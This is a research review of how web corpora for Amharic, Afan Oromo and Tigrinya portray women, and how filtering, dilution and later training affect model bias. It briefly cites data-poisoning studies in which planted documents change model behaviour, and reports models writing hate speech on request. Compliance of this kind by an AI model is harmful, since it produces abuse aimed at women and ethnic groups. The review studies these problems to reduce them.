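Training a model repeatedly on synthetic text can widen the gap between how likely it considers men's and women's biographies. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured this gap by profession over five rounds of training. For chiropractors, it grew from 0.42 to 0.49, with women's biographies considered less likely. For dietitians, it grew from 0.50 to 0.57, with men's considered less likely. But the gap narrowed for dentists and DJs, and under another training method it barely moved for fashion models. Synthetic text therefore doesn't always make stereotypes worse, but it is no more reliable as a source of clean data.

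### When more text does help

Nigatu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting more data may reduce the mixing of languages. This could also reduce harm where the harmful text is mislabelled spam, as it probably was in the Oromo part of CCAligned. But developers who used the same language identification software on a larger crawl would probably collect more of the same spam, so they would have to improve that software as well.

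Better language identification does not remove abusive text that is fluently written. Nigatu and colleagues warn that more data could produce models that "coherently output harmful content". This is plausible, since a model trained on mixed-up text may produce only nonsense, but one that has learned good Amharic from a large corpus can write a clear insult.

A larger corpus also makes strict filtering practical. Discarding half of 16 million sentences leaves 8 million, but discarding half of 1.4 million may leave too few to train a good translation system. In the first worked case, a filter would have to remove about 55% of the harmful sentences to bring the rate back to its original 0.2%, and about 92% to bring the count back to 6,000.

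By this standard, the English word list that Meta's team tested would restore the rate, because it found 71% of toxic comments. The average list in other languages found 23%, so it would not restore the rate, and neither list would restore the count. The benefit of a larger corpus therefore depends on a good filter, which low-resourced languages usually lack.

Adding data helps most directly when the new text comes from sources that write about women more often and more fairly. Suppose a corpus has a million mentions of names, 15% of them female. Adding 200,000 mentions from biographies in which 90% of the names are female would raise the share to 27.5%, while adding 5 million from another crawl with the same skew would leave it at 15%.

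Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested a similar idea on a small English corpus of about 100 million words, in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, such as "She fixed the engine" for "He fixed the engine". This enlarged the corpus by about 59%. They trained one model on this larger corpus and another on the original corpus plus the same number of random duplicate sentences.

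The swapped sentences clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. This is good evidence that the content of the added text matters far more than the amount. But swapping would not work as well for insults. Swapping the genders in "Women drivers are fools" produces an insult to men and leaves the original sentence in the corpus. In Amharic, software would also have to change the verbs, so a list of paired words would not be enough.

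Trhlik and colleagues found that about 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful, and that removing the toxic ones significantly reduced the model's bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect, so the smaller corpus does not explain the reduction.

Polite text can still be full of stereotypes. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that, among models trained on Wikipedia, larger ones showed more gender stereotyping. This finding concerns model size, but it is a reason to check even a respectable source before using it to dilute a bad one.

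### Whether the rate or the count matters to a model

Adding clean text to a corpus lowers the share of harmful text but leaves the number of harmful passages unchanged. This could protect a model that learns mainly from the share, but it does little if the model learns mainly from the number. Recent experiments suggest that which one matters more depends on what the model is learning.

The best evidence for dilution comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into English corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, some once and others up to 256 times, then trained models on each corpus. In nearly all tests, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised the texts less well. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by enlarging the corpus.

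That recommendation holds under conditions that a low-resourced language rarely meets. The researchers first removed matches of the inserted texts from the rest of the corpus, so the added text contained almost no further copies and q in the formula was practically zero. A larger Amharic crawl, however, would bring in more abuse. The researchers also found that models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but demeaning sentences in a shuffled corpus would keep appearing until the end. Larger models memorised more from fewer repetitions, so a developer who enlarges the model along with the corpus may lose some of the benefit of the added data.

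A model could also learn that insults often follow the word for "woman" without memorising the exact wording of those insults.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that when someone plants text to change a model's behaviour, success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen a behaviour that a model has learned to associate with a particular cue. Ordinary abuse of women is rarely planted in this way, so these results are a reason not to assume that dilution always works, but they don't predict the effects of web text.

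The effect may not be gradual either. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that how much a model learns from one part of a mixture can change abruptly when the mixing ratio crosses a threshold. Halving the rate of harmful text could then make a large difference or hardly any, depending on whether the rate crossed that threshold.

How often stereotypes appear in the relevant text seems to matter more than how often they appear in the whole corpus. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained English models that linked certain professions to men or women. In the next stretch of training data, they switched the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender in documents that mentioned those professions, then repeated that stretch of training on the edited text. This reduced but did not eliminate the models' bias in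 working out whom a pronoun referred to.

A developer should therefore apply the mixture formula to each subject separately. If an Amharic corpus has 10,000 sentences about engineers and 95% of them are about men, adding 5 million sentences about football will not change that percentage. Adding 10,000 more sentences about engineers, half of them about women, would lower it to 72.5%.

Even these narrower rates do not fully predict what a model does. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared the output of speech translation models with their training data, word by word. In 173 of the 197 cases where one model produced a feminine form in Spanish, the masculine form of that word was more common in the training data. The models had learned a general preference for masculine forms, but they did not simply copy the more common gender of each word.

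A further experiment suggests that some toxic text can be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean English text constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. With 10% from 4chan, the model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But the researchers could then reduce its toxicity more easily than that of a model trained only on clean text, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated text. A weak adjustment lowered its score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the clean-text model.

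Li and colleagues suggest that the model had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. This is a serious argument against removing every toxic sentence. It gives less support to leaving abuse in an Amharic corpus, because someone would still have to adjust the model to suppress it, and finding the right adjustment took thousands of labelled examples. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the rate and count of toxic text, since both rose together.

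Small models would make it possible to separate the effect of the number of demeaning sentences from the effect of their rate. Trhlik and colleagues needed only about 30 hours of GPU time to train each of theirs. A team could train one model on 2 million Amharic sentences, including 10,000 demeaning ones, a second on 8 million with the same 10,000, and a third on 8 million with 40,000. The first two training sets would have the same count but different rates, while the first and third would have the same rate but different counts. The hard part would be finding and checking 40,000 demeaning sentences.

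The count would still matter to the women in the text, whatever such a test found. Nigatu and colleagues point out that the datasets they examined contain the names of real people, and anyone can download and search the public version of NLLB. If a sentence in it names a woman and insults her, adding 13 million other sentences does not make that sentence harder to find.

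## What models learn from these corpora

A corpus that mostly mentions men or contains a lot of abuse can bias a model, but so can the model's size and its later training on how to answer people and what to refuse. Researchers can separate these causes by changing only the text the model learns from. Very few researchers have done this for a low-resourced language, so most of the evidence shows how models behave but not why.

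### Guessing a hidden word

Nigatu and colleagues came closest to testing how a corpus affects a model, using masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden words in sentences. The team wrote 22 Amharic sentences about occupations such as doctor, teacher and driver, then made variants with adjectives for size, strength, looks and behaviour. For example, "She is the owner of the organization" became "The beautiful girl is the owner of the organization". They hid one noun, verb or adjective at a time to produce 376 test sentences, which native speakers translated into Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. Speakers marked the gender required in each sentence, and the team compared it with the gender of the models' predictions.

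The main model was AfriBERTa, a small model whose original training text included all three languages. The team tested it before and after fine-tuning it on NLLB text. For sentences that called for a female word, the table shows the percentage of the model's first guesses that were of each kind. The number of sentences can be calculated from the published percentages.

| | Female | Male | Neutral | Makes no sense |
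|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic (76 sentences), before | 19.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Amharic, after | 18.4 | 46.1 | 25.0 | 10.5 |
| Afan Oromo (112 sentences), before | 13.4 | 8.9 | 72.3 | 5.4 |
| Afan Oromo, after | 17.0 | 14.3 | 64.3 | 4.5 |
| Tigrinya (65 sentences), before | 26.2 | 44.6 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Tigrinya, after | 55.4 | 10.8 | 27.7 | 6.2 |

In Amharic, the NLLB text made the model both more fluent and more male. Nonsensical guesses fell from 15 to 8, while male guesses rose from 27 to 35. But a change of eight sentences could well be chance, particularly since many of the 76 are variants of the same few. The rise also almost disappears when the model's top five guesses are counted, where the male share went from 32.0% to 33.0%. (The published table for the top five appears to have its female and male columns swapped, judging by the paper's own description of the results.)

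In both languages, training on the NLLB text improved the model's guesses more for sentences that called for a male word than for those that called for a female word. In Afan Oromo, correct male guesses rose from 22 to 44 out of 125, while correct female guesses rose from 15 to 19 out of 112. In Amharic, correct male guesses rose from 42 to 51 out of 75, while correct female guesses fell from 15 to 14.

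Tigrinya is the exception, and it shows the largest change. Where the sentence called for a female word, male predictions fell from 29 to 7 and female predictions rose from 17 to 36. Yet the Tigrinya part of NLLB also has mostly masculine verbs and male names. A likely explanation is that AfriBERTa was poor at Tigrinya at first and then learned enough grammar to use the feminine endings elsewhere in the sentence as cues. If so, more text can correct a male default in a model that is poor at the language, even when the text is mostly about men.

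A second model, mBERT, had not been trained on any of the three languages before the team trained it on NLLB. Where an Amharic sentence called for a female word, it predicted a female word once in 76 attempts and a male word 35 times. Where the sentence called for a male word, it predicted one 38 times out of 75, so the sentence hardly affected how often it predicted a male word. This is the most direct evidence that training on NLLB text can make a model favor male words, although mBERT's Amharic was poor and over a quarter of its predictions made no sense.

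These results do not show the effect of corpus size. Training lasted 100,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 1.6 million examples. If each example was one sentence, the Amharic models were trained on about a tenth of their corpus, while the Tigrinya models were trained on all of theirs at least once.

The paper's text also does not match its table in places. According to the text, the fine-tuned Tigrinya model made more nonsensical guesses for female words (6.49%) than for male ones (2.53%). In the table, the rate for female words (6.15%) is lower than the rate for male ones (10.14%).

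After the Amharic word for "big", the models always predicted a male word, even when the adjective had its feminine ending and the occupation was stereotypically female. This is a grammatical mistake as well as a stereotype, and may come from the rule that makes big objects masculine. The models also associated "nurse" with women in Amharic and "engineer" with men in Tigrinya.

In Afan Oromo, the models always completed the term for a business owner with *abbaa* ("father"). *Abbaa* is part of the ordinary term, as it is in the word for a prosecutor, so this completion reflects vocabulary more than a stereotype about business. But the models also tended to follow "mother" with "house" and "father" with "property".

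A team could find out how much of this comes from the skew in NLLB by fine-tuning one copy of AfriBERTa on the corpus as it is and another on a version with equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences. Without that comparison, any effect of the skew is hard to separate from the effect of training for longer.

### Gender in translation

The English sentence "The nurse helped the doctor" doesn't specify either person's gender, but its Amharic translation does. The sentence has eight possible Amharic translations if respectful forms are counted. In January 2024, Google Translate translated it with a female nurse and a male doctor.

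*Gender Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation for Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afaan Oromo* (Sewunetie, Tonja and colleagues, 2024) tested Google Translate on 2,400 English sentences covering 108 occupations. Half the sentences used masculine words and half used feminine ones, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Three language experts judged each translation, which counted as biased if a majority found that its gender did not match the English. They judged 92.96% of the Afaan Oromo translations biased, 80.96% of the Tigrinya and 72.50% of the Amharic.

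These percentages do not measure how often the system turned women into men. A system that made everyone male would still get the masculine half right, so it would fail on at most 50% of the sentences. The Afan Oromo figure is 93%, so the experts must have marked at least 1,031 of the 1,200 masculine sentences as biased too. Perhaps they counted neutral job titles as a failure to keep the gender, which would explain why the language that marks gender least had the worst result. Poor translation may also have influenced their judgments, since they found translation problems in all but 421 of the 2,400 Afan Oromo sentences.

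The test also provides no evidence about gender bias in models trained on NLLB. Sewunetie and colleagues evaluated only Google Translate for gender bias, because human evaluation was expensive, and scored Meta's NLLB translation model only for overall quality. Nigatu and colleagues nevertheless cite the test as showing that Meta's model is biased against women.

Meta's model did well on an easier test. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) tested a small version of it and several other systems in December 2023 on passages in 26 languages, including Amharic and Afan Oromo. Each passage made one person's gender clear, as in "Sarah is my aunt. I really like her jokes." When translating into English, Meta's model got the gender right 98.0% of the time and GPT-4 99.1%. But every system made more mistakes when the right word was "she" than when it was "he". Robinson and colleagues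 suggest that this may be because the training text has more men in it. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because such different systems share the weakness.

*ConGA* (2026) reports that two more recent translation systems, both based on large language models, still mostly chose masculine forms and rarely chose feminine ones when the English did not indicate a person's gender. This matches the 85% masculine rate described earlier for two other models. The 2,400 Ethiopian test sentences are public, so repeating that evaluation on current systems would be straightforward. The results would be more informative if the experts recorded which gender each translation used, not only whether it was biased.

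### Insults that translation adds

A translation system can also add an insult that was not in the original. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* measured this in 2022 by translating 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with Meta's NLLB model. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", were built from templates and nearly 600 descriptions of people. None of them contained a term from the ETOX word list, so the paper counted any listed term in a translation as added.

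The rate ranged from 0% to 5% and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The upper limit is partly artificial, because the researchers had dropped languages with higher rates, assuming that those languages' word lists were faulty. Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin had rates above 2%. The researchers classify all of these except Tswana and Indonesian as low-resourced. Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya were not among the worst, but added insults in Amharic could easily go uncounted if the word list misses words with prefixes.

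Descriptions of gender and sex led to added toxicity in 0.7% of translations, and descriptions of sexual orientation in 1.5%. The system translated "I love being chubby" into a French sentence containing a vulgar word for female genitals that had no counterpart in the English. It also translated "gangly" into Catalan as a strong insult.

The French error is a hallucination, in which the model writes something with no basis in the original, and the Catalan error is a mistranslation. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers estimated how much each translated word depended on the English sentence rather than on the words the model had already written. They treated words with an English share below 40% as likely hallucinations. Of the toxic words that matched a description in the English, 45.6% were above that level, compared with 54.8% of the harmless ones. Both kinds of error therefore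 seem common, and the measure separates toxic words from harmless ones only weakly.

The researchers recommended removing mistranslated pairs from training data, but left open whether languages with more toxic training text also have more added toxicity. Comparing the two rates across languages would be misleading if both were measured with the same word lists, because a list full of harmless words would raise both rates for that language and create a correlation by itself.

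*Omnilingual MT* (2026) tested four systems on 207 languages and found added toxicity in fewer than 1.5% of each system's translations, a much lower rate than in earlier results. But one of the four was an NLLB model about the same size as the one from 2022, and its rate was only 0.07% when translating from English. The low rates must therefore come largely from the test, which used ordinary, inoffensive sentences and a classifier instead of word lists. On this test, the newer systems did improve on the NLLB model when translating into English, with rates of 0.25% to 0.69% compared with 1.10%.

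### What current chatbots write

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' answers about women with their written depictions of women. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question, and separately had the models write films, podcasts and other media about a person performing each task.

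The models' answers to direct questions were close to those of the people surveyed, but their stories featured men more often. On a scale from −2 (men) to +2 (women), the average moved 0.72 towards men. The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. It was much smaller when the researchers asked in English for stories set outside the United States, so a developer who tested only in English could easily miss it.

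The male share of characters was close to the 75% that studies of film and television report, so the models may have learned it from scripts and stories, but Kazemi and colleagues did not examine any training text. The measurement could also exaggerate the shift in Swahili and Yoruba, which use the same pronoun for "he" and "she". Another model identified each main character's gender. It agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time, but this was measured only on stories where both annotators had settled on a gender. If the model tended to label unclear characters as men, it would overcount male characters in these two languages.

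Stereotyping is not always worse in languages with less text. *SAFARI* (2026) reports stereotype rates for models in English and four African languages. The table shows the English rate followed by the local-language rate for three of the newer models. The rates cover all kinds of stereotypes, including those about ethnic groups and professions.

| Model | Swahili (Kenya) | Akan (Ghana) | Hausa (Nigeria) | Zulu (South Africa) |
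|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 → 26.9 | 14.1 → 29.5 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 12.1 → 17.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2 → 38.8 | 21.4 → 34.4 | 18.7 → 30.7 | 16.0 → 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.0 → 17.0 | 9.3 → 19.5 | 7.8 → 16.8 | 4.5 → 4.2 |

The rates rose sharply in Akan and Hausa but hardly changed in Swahili. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model stereotyped about equally often in English and Swahili. Gemini's stereotypes were blander in Swahili, which the paper attributes to a weaker command of the language. However, *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found stronger gender stereotypes in Persian than in English in all four models it tested.

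Model size is another cause. *EuroGEST* (2025) compared 24 models in 30 European languages and found more gender stereotyping in larger ones, whether or not developers had trained them to follow instructions. Developers often train the small and large versions of a model on much the same text, so the corpus alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The stereotypes may still come from the text, and larger models may learn them better.

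### Hate speech on request

Ibrahim and colleagues found that models did no better than chance in their detection test in Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya. They also asked five models to write hate speech about particular groups of people in Ethiopia, and all five did. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3-8B hesitated first, while Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-1.8B complied immediately. All the published examples demean women, and some demean them for their ethnic group as well as their sex.

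The requests and the published examples were in English, so the results do not show that these models could write convincing abuse in the three Ethiopian and Eritrean languages. The results also record only whether each model complied, not how often. The models must have learned some of the stereotypes from text, but others may have come from the examples in the requests.

Whether a model refuses a request to write abuse depends mainly on later training. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety methods developed in English often work less well in low-resourced languages. A developer could therefore remove much of the abuse from an Amharic corpus and still release a model that writes abuse in Amharic when asked.

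### Advice to a woman under a partner's control

A model can harm a woman without insulting or stereotyping her. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models with a message from a woman who has refused to let her boyfriend track her location. She now blames herself and asks for help writing an apology that promises to do as he says. The researchers varied the boyfriend's excuse and his distress, translated each version into nine languages and collected 3,528 replies.

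They scored whether the model declined to write a letter that gave in to him and whether it recognised her situation. For the second, they gave one point each for calling his behaviour control, telling her she was not at fault and treating the decision as hers. Native speakers with experience in gender-based violence checked about 15% of the scores.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined every time, in every language. The table shows the average results for the other five models.

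| Language | Declined to write the letter | Recognition (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76.1% | 2.18 |
| English | 70.0% | 1.96 |
| Catalan | 61.4% | 2.34 |
| Russian | 55.0% | 2.31 |
| French | 51.8% | 2.30 |
| Arabic | 50.4% | 1.75 |
| Spanish | 47.1% | 2.21 |
| Hindi | 36.1% | 1.80 |
| Chinese | 20.4% | 1.76 |

The amount of text in a language does not predict these results. Chinese has some of the most text and was the worst language for refusals, while Hebrew, with far less, did about as well as English. Catalan did better than Spanish on both measures.

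Chang and colleagues also considered whether models absorb attitudes to partner violence from what people write in each language. The low scores in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese partly support this, but Russian, which they had expected to score low for the same reason, had one of the highest recognition scores.

The choice of model mattered more. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined 84% of the time in English and 2% in Chinese, and Mistral Medium 3.5 declined only 13% of the time in French, its developer's language. GPT-5.5 surely learned from a lot of Chinese text too, but it never wrote the letter in Chinese. This suggests that later training can override much of what a model learns from a corpus, although the companies publish too little about their training to prove it.

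Declining the letter and recognising the problem did not always go together. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a letter agreeing to the tracking in 88% of its replies but averaged 2.36 out of 3 for recognition, so it often told the woman that she was being manipulated and then wrote the letter anyway. Llama 4 Maverick declined 82% of the time but averaged only 0.76 for recognition, leaving many women without the letter or much explanation. The five models declined more often when the boyfriend claimed to be protecting her (67%) than when he said a former girlfriend had cheated on him (45%).

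The researchers tested no Ethiopian or Eritrean language. Even Hebrew and Catalan have far more text online than Afan Oromo or Tigrinya, so a shortage of text could still matter a great deal for women who write in those languages.

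## Filtering harmful text and collecting better text

A developer who finds demeaning text about women in a corpus can delete it or collect better text to add. Researchers have tested many filters, mostly in English, but hardly any of the proposals for collecting better text.

### What filtering costs a small corpus

Any filter leaves some harmful text in place and deletes some harmless text. A stricter setting removes more of both, so the developer has to choose a balance.

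Kreutzer and colleagues measured this trade-off with a filter for language rather than abuse. They compared the filter's choices with labels that volunteers had already given to lines from CCAligned. In corpora where under half the lines were usable, a strong language identification model raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9%. But recall fell by 77.5%, which means the filter also removed most of the good text.

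Filtering the Oromo corpus raised the share of text in Oromo from 2% to 33%, but it also shrank the corpus from about 22,000 sentences to 1,000 and deleted half of the genuine Oromo. Kreutzer and colleagues consider what remained too small to build on, and they are surely right. The corpus was already too small before filtering, though, since 2% of 22,000 is only 440 sentences, and almost none of the deleted text was in Oromo.

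The percentages are also very rough. Only 2 of the 100 Oromo lines that volunteers read were correct, so "half of the genuine Oromo" may mean a single line. The Lingala figures are inconsistent, because they imply that filtering increased the number of Lingala sentences from 1,760 (8% of 22,000) to 2,400 (80% of 3,000).

The pornography in the Oromo sample was probably spam mislabelled as Oromo, so this filter should have removed most of it too. A language filter may therefore be the best first step against pornography in a badly mislabelled corpus.

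Toxicity filters usually delete a much smaller share of a corpus, and even a small corpus remains usable after losing that much text. But the deletions may be concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose 0.1% of sentences are about childbirth and breastfeeding, and a word list deletes 40% of them. The Amharic part of NLLB would still have about 9,700 such sentences, but the Tigrinya part would have only about 830.

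One advantage of small corpora is that people can check what a filter flags before deleting it. If detectors flagged 3% of the Tigrinya text, one speaker could read all 41,700 flagged sentences, at ten seconds each, in about 15 working days. The same job in Amharic would take about 170 days.

### Which women English filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English language models and then tested seven filters. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, identified the people named in them and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. They classed people as Western or post-colonial, with minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, in the second group.

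The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows women's share of the remaining mentions. Before filtering, women made up 21.5% of mentions.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 21.2 |
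| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 21.5 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 21.4 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 | 24.7 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women's under-representation worse. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but tiny. Even the list of sexual words, which removed the most, lowered women's share by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer who wants more women in a corpus would gain much more by choosing different sources.

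The filters affect some groups of women more than others. Among Western women, they most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Part of the gap between women and men therefore comes from deleting sexual text, as the filters' developers intended. Other deletions look like mistakes. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the list of slurs.

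The last two filters in the table are meant to select good writing, but they are poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. The rate of flagged text therefore rose by about 6% and 26% respectively, so a developer who relies on a quality filter to clean a corpus could make it worse.

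### Losing health information and testimony

Word-list filters match words regardless of why someone used them, so they can delete a woman's account of abuse or a clinic's advice on breast cancer along with insults and pornography.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how much of this text filters delete. (Epistemic injustice means wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by leaving out what they have to say.) The team ran four filters on about 103,000 English web documents. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The other three flagged sentences mentioning women and men at about the same rate.

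According to the paper, these figures cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they do not mean that the list would delete 61% of ordinary sentences about women. The paper's description is itself doubtful, because the four rates should then add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 93% for women and 77% for men.

Two linguistics students, a woman and a man, also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure overstates how often filters are wrong in general, since the team chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, including one on how to examine a wart, which a toxicity classifier had flagged. They wanted to keep another 16 as first-person testimony. Nobody counted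 how many sentences were about women's health, abuse or rights, so the amount of such text lost to filtering is unknown.

The filters also missed text that most people would want to remove, such as an advertisement for sexual webcam shows, which all four passed. The students were inconsistent about such text. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as goods, but marked 22 to keep, including an advertisement for escorts, because removal would make sex workers less visible. An agency's advertisement seems a poor record of what sex workers think, and the case for keeping their own accounts is much stronger.

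### Filtering 163 languages at once

*mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of web pages with their images in 163 languages and reports how much most of the filters removed. The table lists the main steps in order.

| What the step removed | Amount |
|---|---|
| Documents under 500 bytes | 50% of documents |
| Menus, advertisements and similar text | 55% of text blocks |
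| Documents that matched an English pattern for adult content | 0.5% of documents |
| Documents with too little text left | 70.6% of documents |
| Near-duplicates | 19% of documents |
| Documents with at least two different words from a toxicity word list | 0.5% to 2.1% of documents, depending on the language's size |
| Documents with sexual images | 0.5% of images |
| Text and images unrelated to the rest of the page | 35% of text blocks and 10% of images |

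Toxicity filtering caused very little of the loss. It removed 0.64% of documents in languages with fewer than 50,000 documents. The final collection has 39,031 documents in Amharic and 3,399 in West Central Oromo, so at that rate the filter would have removed about 250 Amharic documents and 20 Oromo ones. The length rules removed far more, so a developer who needs more Oromo text should look at those first.

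The filter's small downside may also mean that it missed a lot. The pattern for adult content was in English and mostly removed English documents. The word lists were those Meta's team made for NLLB, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Futeral and colleagues required two different listed words because a single one, such as "breast", is often harmless. This is sensible, but the filter would still remove a page on breastfeeding that mentioned one other listed body part.

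They read 1,000 deleted documents each in English and French, their own languages, and found 568 with toxic content. If 568 is the total for both languages, only 28% of the deletions they read were correct. They did not check the filter's deletions in any other language, including the smaller ones, and did not analyse the collection for bias.

Futeral and colleagues filtered text and images separately. This is necessary because filtering only the images can leave hateful captions in the data, as the LAION dataset shows. LAION's developers scored each image for sexual or otherwise unsafe content and recommended leaving out those that scored 0.5 or more. Birhane and colleagues found that 6.25% of the captions beside these images were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But so few images scored this high that, by a rough calculation from the published rates, about two-thirds of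 the hateful captions were beside images that passed. These included the captions about sexual violence against women mentioned earlier.

### Whether some toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues offer the strongest argument against strict filtering. In their experiment, described earlier, a model trained partly on 4chan posts produced more toxic text at first but less after correction.

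Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it can keep separate. A rare concept overlaps with others, so suppressing it also disturbs them. Training a very small test model on more examples of a rare pattern made that pattern overlap less with the rest. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on plenty of abusive text can suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else.

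The benefit depended on how they corrected the model. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on one test, where lower is better.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak adjustment of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

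The gain was small for the first two kinds of correction and large for the other two. With the internal adjustments, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and it rose again beyond that. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. After a strong adjustment, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the model trained on 4chan text and 46% against the model trained without it, but with 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

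These conditions rarely hold for a small language. The models were trained on at least 20 billion tokens of English, while mOSCAR contains only 34 million tokens of Amharic. Making 10% of the Amharic text abusive would take nearly 4 million tokens of abuse, far more than a crawl is likely to contain, so a developer would have to collect more deliberately. Everyone who used the finished model before someone corrected it would get the more toxic version.

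A multilingual model might learn what abuse is from English and apply that knowledge to Amharic. If so, developers could remove abuse from the Amharic training text and the model would still be easy to correct. This seems worth testing, since models for low-resourced languages could then avoid the harm of training on abusive text.

Correction after training has limits too. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on other text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit it. The paper raises the question of whether further training can ever fully remove the effects of toxic text. The models tested are very old now, but for a team that cannot correct a model later, removing abusive text before training is the safer choice.

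### Collecting text that represents women better

Nigatu and colleagues argue that developers look for bias after a dataset is finished, when they should check for it during collection. They recommend involving speakers, representing women's traditions and history, and checking benchmarks for bias at the design stage. The next table gives the evidence for each of these ideas and for publishing audit notes, which Kreutzer and colleagues recommend.

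| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Gender checks during collection | No test in a low-resourced language |
| Participation by speakers | In use for building data, but its effect on the portrayal of women is unmeasured |
| Texts on women's institutions and historical figures | No direct test; adding gender-swapped sentences reduced stereotyping in small English models |
| Benchmarks with enough women | Gender tests for translation exist in all three languages and do reveal errors |
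| Published audit notes | Several collections have them, but their effect on developers is unmeasured |

The checks during collection would take little work. A team could count women's names in each batch of text and look for other sources when their share is low. This would work much better than discovering the shortage after collecting 16 million sentences.

Nigatu and colleagues cite Nekoto and colleagues (2020) as an example of participatory work, in which speakers of African languages helped build translation data and systems. Speakers can spot insults and mistranslations that an outside developer would miss. But involving speakers does not by itself bring more women into the text. Dozens of researchers, many of them African, worked on MAFAND, yet its Amharic text had the lowest share of female names in the audit. To bring more women into the text, speakers would need a say in which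 texts to translate, and the team would need to include women.

Written records of Siiqqee, Ashenda and women who led resistance movements are scarce, so texts about them would have to come partly from interviews and archives. Because collecting text this way is slow, it should go into benchmarks first, or into the last stage of training, where a small amount has more effect. In a benchmark that mentions people by name 500 times, with 50 of those mentions of women, adding 400 mentions of women would bring their share to half. A small team could write and translate those sentences in a few weeks. In a training corpus with 5 million mentions, 15% of them of women, raising the share to 20% would take over 300,000 new mentions of women.

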